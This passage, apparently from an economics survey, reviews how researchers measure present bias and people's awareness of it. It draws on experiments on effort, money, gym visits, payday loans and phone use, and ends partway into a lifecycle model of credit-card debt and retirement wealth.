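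Risk can also hide present bias. Most experimenters ask for many decisions and carry out one at random, so a participant who chooses the tempting option will probably not get it. Reddinger tested whether this matters with 180 online workers, who divided 360 counting tasks between a Wednesday and the Wednesday after. They decided on the Monday before the first Wednesday and again on that Wednesday. Under the usual procedure, each decision had a 10% chance of counting, and the estimated β was 0.895 (standard error 0.058), close to Augenblick and colleagues' estimate for work. When the workers knew that their Wednesday decision would count, β was 0.281 (standard error 0.190).

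Taken literally, a β of 0.281 means the workers gave present effort 3.6 times the weight of future effort. The figure is imprecise. Reddinger also had to use the curvature of effort costs estimated from the group with the usual procedure, because the decisions that were certain to count involved only one exchange rate between the dates. But the difference between the groups is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Reddinger recommends that experimenters include at least one decision whose consequence is substantial, immediate and certain.

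### Changing circumstances

Researchers look for present bias in two ways. They compare choices about near and distant dates, all made on the same day, or they compare an advance plan with what the person later does. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, showed that these comparisons agree only if people's preferences stay the same from one week to the next. Halevy put three questions to economics students at the University of British Columbia:

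- In week 0, what amount next week is as good as $100 now? Call the answer x₁.
- In week 0, what amount in week 5 is as good as $100 in week 4? Call the answer x₂.
- In week 4, what amount next week is as good as $100 now? Call the answer x₃.

Preferences are stationary if only the gap between the payments matters, not their distance from today, so x₁ = x₂. They are time-invariant if the person gives the same answer about "now or next week" no matter when they are asked, so x₁ = x₃. They are time-consistent if the person ranks two dated payments the same way in advance and when the earlier one is due, so x₂ = x₃. Any two of these properties imply the third.

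A person who fits the β–δ model might answer $107, $104 and $107. This person's preferences are time-invariant, and they demand more for waiting whenever the sooner payment is immediate. A student who answers $104, $104 and $107 shows no present bias in week 0 but still abandons the plan in week 4. Present bias would have raised the first answer too, so something else must have changed between week 0 and week 4. A student who answers $107, $104 and $104 reverses preferences in week 0 but then keeps to the plan, as a distrustful person would after learning to trust the payer.

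In Halevy's main analysis, 56 of the 117 students were time-consistent to the dollar. Of the other 61, 25 had stationary preferences, so a researcher who questioned them only in week 0 would have missed their inconsistency. Only 3 of the 117 showed the β–δ pattern, in which both answers about immediate payments are the same and the advance answer is lower. Another 15 gave different answers for near and distant dates in week 0 but kept to their plans.

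Lack of cash seems to explain some of the changes. Twenty-five students took every immediate payment on the $100 list in at least one of the two weeks, however much they could have earned by waiting. Only 4 of them gave the same answer in both weeks. Among the other 92 students, 41 were still time-inconsistent.

Some of the remaining inconsistency may be noise. A student whose answers vary by a dollar or two will fail an exact test of consistency by chance, and when Halevy allowed a dollar of slack, the share of time-consistent students rose from 48% to 60%. Of the 61 who were inconsistent by the exact test, 37 became less patient and 24 became more patient, not significantly different from an even split. The rewards were also money, for which researchers find little present bias, so Halevy's results provide little evidence about how common present bias is over effort or food. They do show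 that a preference reversal among choices made on one day is weak evidence that a person will break a plan, and that a broken plan is weak evidence of the preferences in the β–δ model. To separate the possibilities, a researcher needs the answers to all three questions.

### Complexity

To decide what $50 in a year is worth now, a steadily impatient person has to apply the same monthly discount twelve times. Few people do this in their heads. If people instead pick a value that seems reasonable and adjust it too little for the length of the delay, they will discount a one-month delay too much and a seven-year delay too little. Economists have usually interpreted this pattern as evidence of hyperbolic discounting or present bias.

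Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this explanation with "atemporal mirrors", which are choices that involve the same arithmetic as delayed payments but no waiting. The mirror of "$50 in 12 months" is "$50 shrunk 12 times", where each step reduces the amount by 4%. The correct value is 50 × 0.96¹², or $30.64. Participants used price lists to choose between the shrinking payment and a range of plain dollar amounts. All payments were immediate, so time preferences could not affect the answers, and any answer other than the correct one lost money.

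The participants undervalued payments that shrank a few times and greatly overvalued those that shrank many times. When Enke and colleagues fitted the β–δ model to these answers, they estimated the correct discount factor for each step, 0.96, and a β of 0.85 (standard error 0.01). With these estimates, the model predicts that people will value $50 shrunk once at about $41, although it is worth $48. An economist who saw the same numbers in an experiment with real delays would have reported strong present bias.

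All 500 participants also completed 18 lists with delays in place of shrinking, each with an exact mirror. In the delay lists, the annual discount rate that people's choices implied fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year of delay. In the mirrors it fell by 4.8 points for every twelve steps, or 86% as fast. The values people gave to delayed payments correlated at 0.34 with the values they gave to the matching mirrors, after controlling for the length of the delay. A habit of switching near the middle of every list could produce some of this correlation, but that isn't a time preference either.

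The delays in this comparison were hypothetical, which allowed Enke and colleagues to ask about waits of up to seven years. They found similar results in a separate experiment with real food-delivery vouchers and delays of up to a year. They also asked participants how sure they were of their valuations. People who were certain, and who gave the same answer when a list came up twice, showed only about 10% as much decline in impatience as the others. In another test, the hyperbolic pattern became stronger when Enke and colleagues wrote $40 as "(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12", or wrote the dates in a similar way, and gave people 25 seconds to answer.

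These errors affect some methods of estimating β much more than others. A researcher who fits the β–δ model to valuations over many delays infers β from the shape of the discount curve, and insensitivity to delay bends that curve in the same way as present bias. With a front-end delay, the researcher compares two questions with the same gap between payments, only one of which offers an immediate payment. People who underreact to the length of the gap will make about the same error in both questions, so the error cannot make them look less patient when the sooner payment is immediate.

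The data support this reasoning. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments four or six months into the future, the implied annual discount rate fell by 4.2 percentage points, as present bias predicts. When they added the same number of shrinking steps to both sides of a mirror, the rate rose by 3.8 points, so errors alone moved it in the opposite direction. The front-end delay also had no larger effect on people who were unsure of their answers. Some present bias over money therefore remains, though much less than the same researchers estimated from the shape of the curve. Nobody has yet established how much complexity affects choices over effort and food, which also require people to combine amounts and dates.

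### New information between plan and choice

Choices about work avoid many of the problems with choices about money, but researchers who use them usually infer present bias from revised plans, and people also revise plans because they have learned something new. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, ask when a researcher can tell the two reasons apart. Their benchmark is a time-consistent person with correct beliefs about what might happen. This person chooses in advance the option with the highest expected utility, and on the day picks the best option given what they know by then.

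In a 1998 study, Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack a week ahead, then unexpectedly let them choose again on the day. About 50% chose the healthy snack in advance, but only about 20% did on the day. Economists often cite this as an example of present bias.

Strack and Taubinsky reproduce these figures in an example where nobody has present bias. On the day, each person has an 80% chance of feeling normal and preferring the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility, and a 20% chance of having overeaten and preferring the healthy snack by 5 units. Someone who doesn't yet know how they will feel expects the unhealthy snack to be worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 relative to the healthy one, so they choose the healthy snack. Suppose that 38% of people don't know in advance how they will feel, and the other 62% do. In advance, all of the 38% and a fifth of the 62% choose the healthy snack,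 about 50% in total. On the day, only the 20% who have overeaten choose it. About 30% of people switch from the healthy snack to the unhealthy one, and nobody switches the other way.

The example works because a choice shows which snack a person prefers but not how strongly. No matter how rarely people want the healthy snack on the day, a researcher can assume that when they do, they want it strongly enough to justify choosing it in advance.

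Strack and Taubinsky's main theorem generalizes the point. It applies when the options lie along a line, such as the share of a job to do today, and on the day the person has a favorite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Suppose the researcher knows how the person ranked all the options in advance, and exactly how often each possible ranking occurs on the day. The researcher can then rule out time consistency only if the person prefers some option A to another option B in advance but always prefers B to A on the day.

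In the snack study, this would require every person who chose the healthy snack in advance to want the unhealthy one on the day. For someone who plans to do half of a job today, every revision would have to be in the same direction, so a strong average shift is not enough. Assuming that each extra task is more unpleasant than the last hardly helps. Strack and Taubinsky knew of no experiment on revised plans that had found such a complete reversal. A person who always expects to have more free time than they do is also not time-consistent by this definition, but the theorem implies that revised plans alone cannot establish such false beliefs either.

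### One set of choices, many values of β

The theorem concerns whether a researcher can detect time inconsistency at all, and Strack and Taubinsky also show how much an estimate of β can depend on assumptions about information. They consider people who plan to do 50% of a job on the first date and then do 45% on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. These figures roughly match Augenblick and colleagues' results.

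The estimating equation from the previous section treats the unexplained variation in people's choices as noise that averages zero. To see what this assumes, let θ₁ and θ₂ be multipliers for how unpleasant work is on the first and second dates. If x is the share of the work that the person does on the first date and γ is the curvature of effort costs, the best choice on that day satisfies

(γ − 1) × log(x / (1 − x)) = log β + log(expected θ₂ / θ₁)

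The 50/50 plan implies that the person originally expected work to be equally unpleasant on both dates, but the logarithm of the ratio need not average zero. If θ₁ is 0.5 on half of days and 1.5 on the other half, it averages 1, but its logarithm averages −0.14. If the person learns θ₁ but nothing new about θ₂, the last term in the equation averages +0.14. A time-consistent person would then do more than half the work on the first date, at least by this logarithmic measure, and a person who does less must have a stronger present bias than the usual equation implies.

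Under the assumptions that Strack and Taubinsky consider, the shocks follow a bell curve in logarithms. If m is the average of log(x / (1 − x)) and v is its variance, the formulas in Strack and Taubinsky's appendix all have the form

log β = (γ − 1) × m + K × (γ − 1)² × v / 2

In the example, m is about −0.20 and v is about 0.25. The number K depends only on what people learn and when they learn it. The usual equation assumes that K is 0.

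| What people learn about the cost of work | K | β if γ = 2 | β if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both costs on the first work date; the costs are unrelated and equally variable | 0 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| First cost already known when planning; second cost learned on the first date | 1 | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Second cost already known when planning; first cost learned on the first date | −1 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| First cost on the first date; nothing new about the second until later | −1 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
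| Both costs on the first date; the second equals the first times a random factor | 1 | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| First cost on the first date; the second tends to move in the same direction by more | 5 | 1.53 | 8.17 |
| First cost on the first date; the second tends to move in the same direction by less | −3 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Every row fits the same choices perfectly. The two extreme values come from assuming that an unusually easy day now predicts how hard later work will be. Easier-than-average days are common in this model because a few very hard days pull the average up. If later work tends to become easier by an even larger proportion, it makes sense to postpone a great deal. People who postpone only a little must then care far more about the future than about the present, so β is 8.17. If later work tends to become only slightly easier, it makes sense to do more now. People who postpone anyway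 must be extremely present-biased, so β is 0.15.

A researcher could reasonably reject the assumptions that imply people weight the future eight times as heavily as the present, since that is implausible. But the less extreme rows still range from 0.41 to 1.11, and it is hard to say which row describes students planning their week, because students may learn about either cost. A student who hears in week 2 about an exam in week 3 has learned about the second cost, while one who wakes up with a cold has mostly learned about the first.

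New information can also lead people to revise their plans, and how much this matters depends on how large such shocks are. If revisions mostly reflected stable present bias, the same people should revise their plans by similar amounts on different occasions. In a food-choice experiment by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, people's tendency to switch to less healthy food was only weakly correlated between two occasions (0.2 to 0.33). Strack and Taubinsky square these correlations and conclude that stable differences explain 4% to 11% of the variation in revisions. These estimates may be too low, because if both occasions measure one stable trait with equal noise, the share is the correlation itself, or 20% to 33%. Either way, most of the variation is unstable, although some of it could come from careless answers rather than new information.

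Strack and Taubinsky put the stable share in the work experiment by Augenblick and colleagues at no more than 2%. They also calculate which values of β fit the data if taste shocks can affect how unpleasant the work is on both dates. Even without the most extreme 20% of individual estimates, any β from 0.66 to 1.12 fits the data. That range runs from strong present bias to future bias, with the published estimate of 0.89 near the middle. Information about who accepts a commitment contract can narrow the range, but not to a single value.

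### Pricing out

Researchers can solve much of this problem by measuring both which option people prefer and how strongly they prefer it. Strack and Taubinsky suggest a version of the snack study in which people state, both in advance and on the day, how much money they would give up to get their preferred snack. The money would come from a payment due well after the snack.

Suppose a person would give up $1 in advance to have the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, there is an 80% chance that the person would pay $1 to have the unhealthy snack and a 20% chance that they would pay $5 to have the healthy one. On average, the healthy snack is then worth 0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20 more than the unhealthy one. For a time-consistent person with correct beliefs, the advance value must equal this average, because it already accounts for both possibilities. The drop from $1 to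 $0.20 is therefore evidence of time inconsistency. The researcher can no longer attribute the drop to a rare but strong desire for the healthy snack, because the $5 answer measures how strong that desire is.

The same approach gives an estimate of β for work. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin asked people how much they would work for different amounts of money, paid later. When people choose in advance, both the work and the pay are in the future, so β applies to both and cancels. On the day of the work, β applies only to the pay, so they demand 1/β times as much. Suppose someone asks for $10 in advance for a set of tasks. On the day, they ask for $8 half of the time, when work is easy, and $17 the other half, when they are busy. The average is $12.50, so β is 10 / 12.50 = 0.8. Averaging the prices first matters because the separate ratios, 1.25 and 0.59, average 0.92, which would understate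 the bias by more than half.

The method requires that whatever people learn between the two decisions does not change how much they value the money, so the payment should be some way off. A cold or a busy afternoon changes how unpleasant work is today, but it hardly affects how useful $10 will be in a few months. The researcher also has to know how utility rises with money, and usually assumes that it is linear for small amounts. Finally, the value people place on the money must not depend on the snack or the work.

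Strack and Taubinsky point out that researchers could use a second work date a year away instead of money, since few people learn anything in a week that changes how unpleasant they expect a task to be next year. If researchers do use money, large sums are a poor choice when the decisions are far apart and incomes are unstable. A person who loses their job between the two decisions will value later money differently, and cash constraints will again affect the estimate.

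### Doing unpleasant work early

People sometimes show the opposite of present bias. *An Investigation of Time Inconsistency* presents four studies of "reverse time inconsistency", in which people plan to take a smaller reward early but decide to wait for a larger one once the smaller one is available immediately. The pattern was more common when the delays were no longer than about a week.

A work experiment published in 2024, designed to detect whether people foresee their own present bias, produced an even clearer case. Its 82 participants had four days to transcribe about 20 rows of Greek letters, the same task that Augenblick and colleagues used. Each day they chose whether to do all the work "today" or "not today", and the number of rows depended on the day they picked.

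In the main analysis, which covered 52 of the participants, people chose "today" in 78% of the decisions between two dates. Even when waiting would have reduced the work, for example from 25 rows to 20, they chose "today" 52% of the time. The β–δ model can fit these choices only with a β above 1, estimated at 1.54 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.96).

This number probably does not describe a general preference for future comfort over present comfort, because people who divided the same kind of work between two weeks had a β of about 0.89. People also could not avoid a session by finishing early, because everyone in both experiments had to log in and do some work on every date. Participants probably weren't trying to avoid further decisions either. They were at least as likely to choose "today" on Tuesday as on Monday, even though finishing on Monday spared them up to 19 decisions the next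 day and finishing on Tuesday spared them only 9.

Dread of the work ahead could make people finish early. But in the version of dread that Augenblick and colleagues modeled, it would also lead people to do more of a divisible job on the first date, and the researchers found the reverse. They thought it most plausible that people feel an urge to start a task. When the work is divisible, a person can satisfy that urge by doing a few rows and leaving the rest for later, but when it is all or nothing, they can only start by doing the whole job. If this is right, many people have both an urge to start and a wish to postpone effort, and the β that a researcher estimates depends partly on whether the experiment lets them act on both.

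## Measuring whether people foresee their own present bias

Two people with the same β can behave differently if only one of them expects to give in to present bias. A person who knows they tend to put off paperwork may start early or ask a friend to check on them, while a person who trusts their own plans will do neither. Economists therefore need to know both people's β and what they believe about their future choices to predict their behavior.

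In 2001, O'Donoghue and Rabin proposed describing this belief with a second parameter, β̂, which is the β a person expects to have in the future. A sophisticated person has a β̂ equal to β. A fully naive person has a β̂ of 1, and so expects to have no present bias from tomorrow on. A partially naive person has a β̂ between β and 1, and so expects some present bias, but less than they will have.

### Two days to fill in a form

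Suppose someone must fill in a form today or tomorrow, or else pay a fine later. Filling in the form causes 8 units of discomfort today or 10 tomorrow, when the person will be busier, and paying the fine causes 12. The person's β is 0.7, and δ is 1.

If the form is still blank tomorrow, the person will compare 10 now with 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 later and leave it blank. A fully naive person instead expects to compare 10 with 12 tomorrow and fill in the form, so today they compare 8 with 0.7 × 10 = 7 and postpone it. The next day they postpone it again and pay the fine. A sophisticated person knows that postponing today means paying the fine, so they compare 8 with 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 and fill in the form today.

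A partially naive person expects to fill in the form tomorrow if β̂ × 12 is more than 10, so if β̂ is above 0.83. With a β̂ of 0.82 they act today, and with a β̂ of 0.85 they pay the fine, so a small difference in beliefs can have a large effect.

These choices cannot identify both parameters. A person with no present bias would also fill in the form today, because 8 is less than 10. Someone who postpones twice may be naive with a β of 0.7 or sophisticated with a β of 0.5. The sophisticated person foresees the fine, but today it weighs only 0.5 × 12 = 6, less than the 8 units of discomfort.

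In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) write that a researcher needs to know how people want to behave in the future, how they expect to behave, and how they then behave. The gap between wishes and expectations reflects the bias people foresee, and the gap between expectations and behavior reflects the bias they miss. Economists often summarize the result as the share of present bias that a person foresees, (1 − β̂) / (1 − β), which is 0 for a fully naive person and 1 for a sophisticated one. If β is 0.7 and β̂ is 0.85, the share is one half.

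### Predictions about one's own work

The most direct method is to ask people what they will choose and then see what they do. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) followed 100 participants for seven weeks. Participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, both immediately and on later dates. They also predicted how many they would choose when the work was immediate.

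The pay always came later than the work, so, as with pricing out, β cancels in advance choices and lowers only the value of the pay on the day. People therefore add tasks until the discomfort of one more equals the wage when they choose in advance, but only β times the wage when they choose on the day. With the effort cost e^γ used earlier, that discomfort is proportional to e^(γ−1), which gives

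β = (tasks chosen on the day / tasks chosen in advance)^(γ−1)

β̂ = (tasks predicted for the day / tasks chosen in advance)^(γ−1)

Researchers can infer γ from how the number of tasks people choose changes with the wage. If γ is 3, for example, doubling the wage raises the number of tasks by about 41%. Suppose a person with this γ chooses 40 tasks in advance, predicts that they will choose 39 on the day, and then chooses 36. Their β is (36/40)² = 0.81 and their β̂ is (39/40)² ≈ 0.95, so they foresee about a quarter of their present bias.

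Augenblick and Rabin's participants chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, and the estimated β was 0.83. According to the estimates, they foresaw at most 24% of their present bias, or a β̂ of at least 0.96. In a later experiment with a similar design, Fedyk found that people expected others to have a β of 0.87, close to the actual 0.82 to 0.86, but expected to have no present bias themselves.

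The calculation attributes the whole gap between prediction and behavior to β̂. Carrera and colleagues point out that Augenblick and Rabin had to assume people know in advance how unpleasant the work will be. Even someone with no present bias will predict too many tasks if they always underestimate how busy next week will be.

Rewarding accurate predictions can also distort them. A sophisticated person could deliberately predict a high number so that they would work harder on the day to avoid losing the reward. A very small reward reduces this problem, but people may then answer carelessly.

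### Separate estimates for money and effort

Augenblick and Rabin could not distinguish present bias for money from present bias for effort, because their participants always received the money after doing the work. They assumed that β and β̂ were the same for both, although other experiments have found much weaker present bias for money.

Cerrone and colleagues avoided this assumption in a three-day online experiment by making all payments on the evening of day 3. Each day, participants chose how many transcription jobs to do that day and on any remaining days, at rates from 1 to 9 pence per job. On days 1 and 2, they also predicted the choices they would make the next day. Pay was still in the future on days 1 and 2 but effectively immediate on day 3, so the researchers could estimate β for money by comparing same-day work on day 3 with same-day work on the earlier days. They estimated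 β for effort by comparing how much work people chose for the same day and for later days.

Participants chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a future day, and predicted a difference of 10%. Depending on the specification, estimates for effort ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 for β and from 0.80 to 0.88 for β̂. For money, participants showed no significant present bias on average, and about as many were future-biased as present-biased. About three quarters of participants correctly foresaw the direction of their bias.

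When Cerrone and colleagues fitted a model with a single β and a single β̂ to the same data, they estimated β at 0.71 and β̂ at 0.74, which would imply that people foresaw 90% of their bias. In the comparable model with separate parameters for effort and money, the estimates for effort were 0.70 and 0.80, which implies that people foresaw 67%. This is probably because, in these models, a person who works today for later pay counts the effort in full, and only β for money lowers the value of the pay. Participants had little present bias over money, so they had little bias to misjudge when they predicted this kind of work. A researcher who assumes a single β will interpret their accurate predictions as awareness of present bias over effort too.

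This assumption made awareness look higher here, so it cannot explain why Augenblick and Rabin found so little. Cerrone and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to predict their choices one day ahead than a week ahead. Their estimates are also imprecise, since the main analysis included only 80 participants. For effort, β and β̂ did not differ significantly, and in the models with separate parameters, β̂ did not differ significantly from 1 either. The predictions themselves are better evidence of some awareness, because participants expected to take on significantly less work when it was immediate.

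### Demand for commitment

Before researchers began to collect predictions, they mostly inferred awareness from people's demand for commitment devices, such as savings accounts that penalize missed deposits. Neither a time-consistent person nor a fully naive one expects to benefit from such a restriction. Only someone who expects to break a plan has a reason to want it, so economists often treated demand for commitment as proof of sophistication. Refusing commitment did not prove naivete, because a sophisticated person may want to stay flexible in case of illness or a busy week.

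Carrera and colleagues tested this reasoning with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer could never pay more, yet 49% chose it. The share was 64% when the target was 8 visits and 32% when it was 16. Members randomly assigned the 12-visit offer went to the gym 3.5 more times on average. By the usual reasoning, these results would show that many members knew they had a self-control problem and that the conditional offers helped.

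The researchers also offered members contracts that paid $80 if they visited the gym fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted. About half of the people who took a contract for more visits also took one for fewer, which a single self-control problem does not easily explain. Carrera and colleagues concluded that many people misjudge the value of an unfamiliar contract, and that some may feel pressure to accept. They found no sign that members had mixed up the two kinds of contract or stopped paying attention.

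In another part of the experiment, a randomly chosen group saw their own past attendance and learned that members tended to overestimate their future visits. Their average β̂ fell from 0.86 to 0.78, which means they became more aware of their present bias, but they also became less likely to accept a contract for more visits. To see why, suppose a member values the extra exercise at $20, would lose $80 by missing the target, and thinks there is a 10% chance of missing it. The expected loss is $8, so the contract looks worthwhile. If the member then realizes that the chance is 40%, the expected loss rises to $32, which is more than the extra exercise is worth to them.

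People who are only partly aware of their bias may also choose penalties that are too weak. In *When Commitment Fails*, a field experiment on savings accounts, low-income clients chose their own savings plans and penalties for missing payments. Fifty-five percent of those who opened an account defaulted and lost money.

### What an incentive is worth

Carrera and colleagues also measured awareness by asking gym members how much they would pay for a reward for each visit. Suppose a member expects to go 8 times, and the reward rises by $1 per visit. If the member expects to go exactly as often as they now want to, the increase is worth about $8 to them, because any extra visit it prompts would be barely worth making. If they value the increase at $10, the other $2 is what they would pay to get themselves to exercise more, which Carrera and colleagues call the behavior change premium.

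On average, members valued getting themselves to make one more visit at $1.78 to $3.00. The information about overestimation raised this premium but lowered demand for contracts. Members with a higher premium were no more likely to take a contract, which is further evidence against using contracts to measure awareness.

The researchers used the premium, along with predicted and actual attendance under different rewards, to estimate an average β of 0.55 and β̂ of 0.84. Members therefore foresaw a little over a third of their present bias. The model also accurately predicted people's responses to the $80 targets, which the researchers had not used to estimate it.

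### Payday loans

Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, used a similar method to study payday loans, which typically cost $15 per $100 borrowed for two weeks. In early 2019 they surveyed 1,205 borrowers at 41 stores in Indiana, then followed their borrowing in a statewide database.

Borrowers predicted a 70% chance of taking out another loan within eight weeks, and 74% of the control group did so, which means borrowers underestimated their borrowing by 4 percentage points. The 103 experts whom the researchers surveyed had expected them, on average, to underestimate it by 30 points. Borrowers who had taken out three or fewer loans in the previous six months underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 points, while more experienced borrowers were right on average.

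Borrowers were also offered $100 if they stayed out of payday debt for those eight weeks, and they reported what certain payment would be just as good. They expected this incentive to lower their chance of borrowing from 70% to 50%, which would raise their chance of earning the $100 from 30% to 50%. A time-consistent person who didn't mind risk would value the incentive at about $40, which is $100 times the average of those two chances of earning it. Borrowers valued it at $52. They also disliked risk, which should have lowered their valuation, so they must have been willing to pay at least $12 to borrow less.

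In a simplified version of the model, these figures are enough to estimate both parameters:

- Paying $12 for a 20-point reduction in the chance of a loan means that avoiding one loan is worth $60. The average loan was $373, or about $427 with fees. A borrower who takes another loan also gives up the incentive, so over the range from $0 to $100 the average later cost is about $477. The $60 is 13% of this, so β̂ is about 0.87.
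- Borrowers expected $100 to change their chance of borrowing by 20 points, so their 4-point prediction error is equivalent to $20. Dividing $427 − $20 by $427 gives a ratio of β to β̂ of about 0.95, and β is therefore about 0.83.

When Allcott and colleagues allowed for different degrees of risk aversion, they estimated β̂ at 0.76 to 0.87 and β at 0.74 to 0.83. Borrowers thus had substantial present bias but foresaw most of it.

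This conclusion depends on what borrowers believed about the incentive. They said they expected it to lower borrowing by 20 points, but it lowered borrowing by only about 4. Allcott and colleagues assume that borrowers reported their expectations honestly, and think many forgot about the unfamiliar offer. If borrowers had exaggerated to please the researchers and really expected a drop of 4 points, the same prediction error would be equivalent to about $100, and the ratio of β to β̂ would be roughly 0.77, which implies considerable naivety. The model also attributes the error to present bias alone, although borrowers might instead have been too optimistic about their income.

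### Phone use

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied about 2,000 American adults in 2020 with an Android app that recorded their phone use. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. One randomly chosen group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Another could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Participants also predicted their own future use.

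The payment reduced use by 56 minutes a day. The limits reduced it by 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks and by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. People in the control group used the apps 6.1 minutes a day more than they had predicted, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use.

The model measures temptation in dollars instead of using β. Temptation is how much more a person values an hour of use in the moment than they did beforehand. Since $2.50 an hour reduced daily use by 56 minutes, a reduction of 24.3 minutes corresponds to about $1.09 an hour. The prediction error of 6.1 minutes corresponds to $0.27 an hour, so people underestimated temptation by about 25%.

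The main assumption is that time limits remove temptation completely. If they removed only half of it, temptation would be worth about $2.17 an hour, and people would have underestimated it by only 13%. Allcott and colleagues' alternative estimates of temptation range from about $1 to $3 an hour. They also estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, because using the apps today makes people want to use them more later. If habits worked this way, the effect of the limits should have grown over time, but it declined slightly.

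The time limits are a form of commitment, so the doubts about gym contracts might apply to them too. Allcott and colleagues point out that their participants kept using the limits for twelve weeks, rather than accepting an offer once. Those who set stricter limits were also more likely to say they wanted to use their phones less. These patterns would be surprising if people had set limits by mistake. But the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use. In a later policy paper, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) say that offering the feature alone would probably have had a smaller effect. They also note that short videos have become much more popular since 2020, so the temptation may have changed.

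### Why awareness differs between studies

The share of their own present bias that people foresee varies widely. In the table, the shares for Cerrone and colleagues and for the gym and payday loan studies are calculated from the published values of β and β̂.

| Study | Behavior | β | β̂ | Share of bias foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and Rabin | Transcription, a week or more ahead | 0.83 | 0.96 or more | At most 24% |
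| Cerrone and colleagues | Transcription, a day ahead | 0.70–0.79 | 0.80–0.88 | 57–67% |
| Carrera and colleagues | Gym visits | 0.55 | 0.84 | 36% |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 | Payday loans | 0.74–0.83 | 0.76–0.87 | 76–92% |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2021 | Phone use | – | – | About 75% |

Experience may explain part of this variation. Payday borrowers face the same decision every few weeks, have a lot of money at stake, and can easily see the result, while few people have practice predicting how much meaningless text they will transcribe. But gym members also have many chances to learn and still overestimate their attendance.

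People who learn from experience may not be able to apply the lesson elsewhere. Experienced payday borrowers predicted their ordinary borrowing correctly but were no better than others at predicting how they would respond to the $100 incentive. In the experiment by Cerrone and colleagues, people with stronger present bias over effort also tended to have stronger present bias over money, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation between β̂ for effort and β̂ for money was only 0.30, so how well someone foresees their bias over effort only weakly predicts how well they foresee it over money.

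## Estimating present bias from behavior outside experiments

Most experiments on present bias involve small payments or dull tasks over a few weeks. Economists also want to know how much present bias affects borrowing, retirement saving and health, so they estimate β from records of what people do in ordinary life. Outside an experiment, nobody offers people the same choice with and without a front-end delay. Researchers therefore have to use one set of records to work out both how heavily people discount the future and how much they like or dislike each option.

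### A calibration of retirement saving

Before estimating a model, researchers can calibrate it, which means putting in plausible numbers and checking whether it predicts effects of roughly the right size. DellaVigna's example uses a 2001 study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea of a company's 401(k) plan, an American retirement account to which many employers add money. About 45% of new employees took part when they had to sign up, compared with about 90% when the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. The standard model also predicts that more people will take part if they don't have to fill in forms, but it is doubtful that a few forms could matter so much to nearly half of the employees.

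Suppose an employee who earns $38,000 a year saves 6% of it, or about $6 a day, and the employer adds $3. DellaVigna sets δ at 0.9998 per day (0.93 per year) and assumes that savings earn just enough interest to offset this discounting. An employee without present bias then neither gains nor loses by moving their own $6 to retirement, and the benefit of enrolling is the $3 match. For a 30-year-old who will retire in 35 years, or 12,775 days, the matching payments are worth

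3 × (1 − 0.9998¹²⁷⁷⁵) / (1 − 0.9998) = $13,835

This employee should enroll unless doing the paperwork is worse than losing $13,835. Even a year before retirement, the figure is above $1,000. A couple of hours of forms can't plausibly be that bad, so the default should have made almost no difference.

Present bias alone does not explain why employees put off enrolling. If a sophisticated employee with a β of 0.8 waits 30 days, they lose $90 in matching payments, which they value at $72 today. In return, they discount the cost of the paperwork by 20% and avoid cutting their spending today. The delay is worthwhile only if the paperwork costs about $350 or more. A naive employee expects to enroll tomorrow, so they compare the paperwork with the loss of a single day's match. If the paperwork costs more than about $6, they wait, make the same comparison the next day, and never enroll.

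This calculation assumes that the paperwork is equally unpleasant every day. DellaVigna also considers a cost that varies at random. If every cost from $40 to $60 is equally likely, an employee without present bias enrolls on the first day when it is below about $51. A naive employee with a β of 0.8 waits for a cost below $39.55, and so never enrolls. If the cost instead ranges from $0 to $100, with the same average, the two thresholds are about $24 and $18. The naive employee then enrolls after five or six days on average, compared with four for someone without present bias.

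The same β can therefore lead to endless procrastination or hardly any, depending on how the burden of acting varies from day to day, which researchers do not observe. The calibration gives a strong reason to doubt that steady discounting and ordinary paperwork explain the default effect, but it cannot measure β. Employees who never thought about the plan would also have stayed with the default.

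### Credit-card debt and retirement wealth

In *Estimating Discount Functions with Consumption Choices over the Lifecycle*, Laibson, Repetto and Tobacman (2007) studied American households that pay high interest on credit-card debt while building up wealth in houses and retirement accounts, two behaviors that require different degrees of patience. Laibson, Lee and colleagues (2023) revised the paper with newer data, focusing on households that have a credit card and whose head finished high school but not college. Among those aged 51 to 60, half carry card debt from month to month, yet the indebted households have average wealth of 4.65 times the average income for their age.

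To see how debt and wealth separate β from δ, suppose a person has a β of 0.53 and a δ of 0.99 per year, and values an extra dollar of spending equally in every year. If they borrow a dollar on a card at 11%, the $1.11 they repay next year counts as only 0.53 × 0.99 × 1.11 = 58 cents today, so they borrow. They would also invest a dollar in an asset that pays 5 cents a year and can be sold for a dollar after 30 years. The annual payments and the sale price are together worth $1.07 to them today, because β applies only once, however long the wait.

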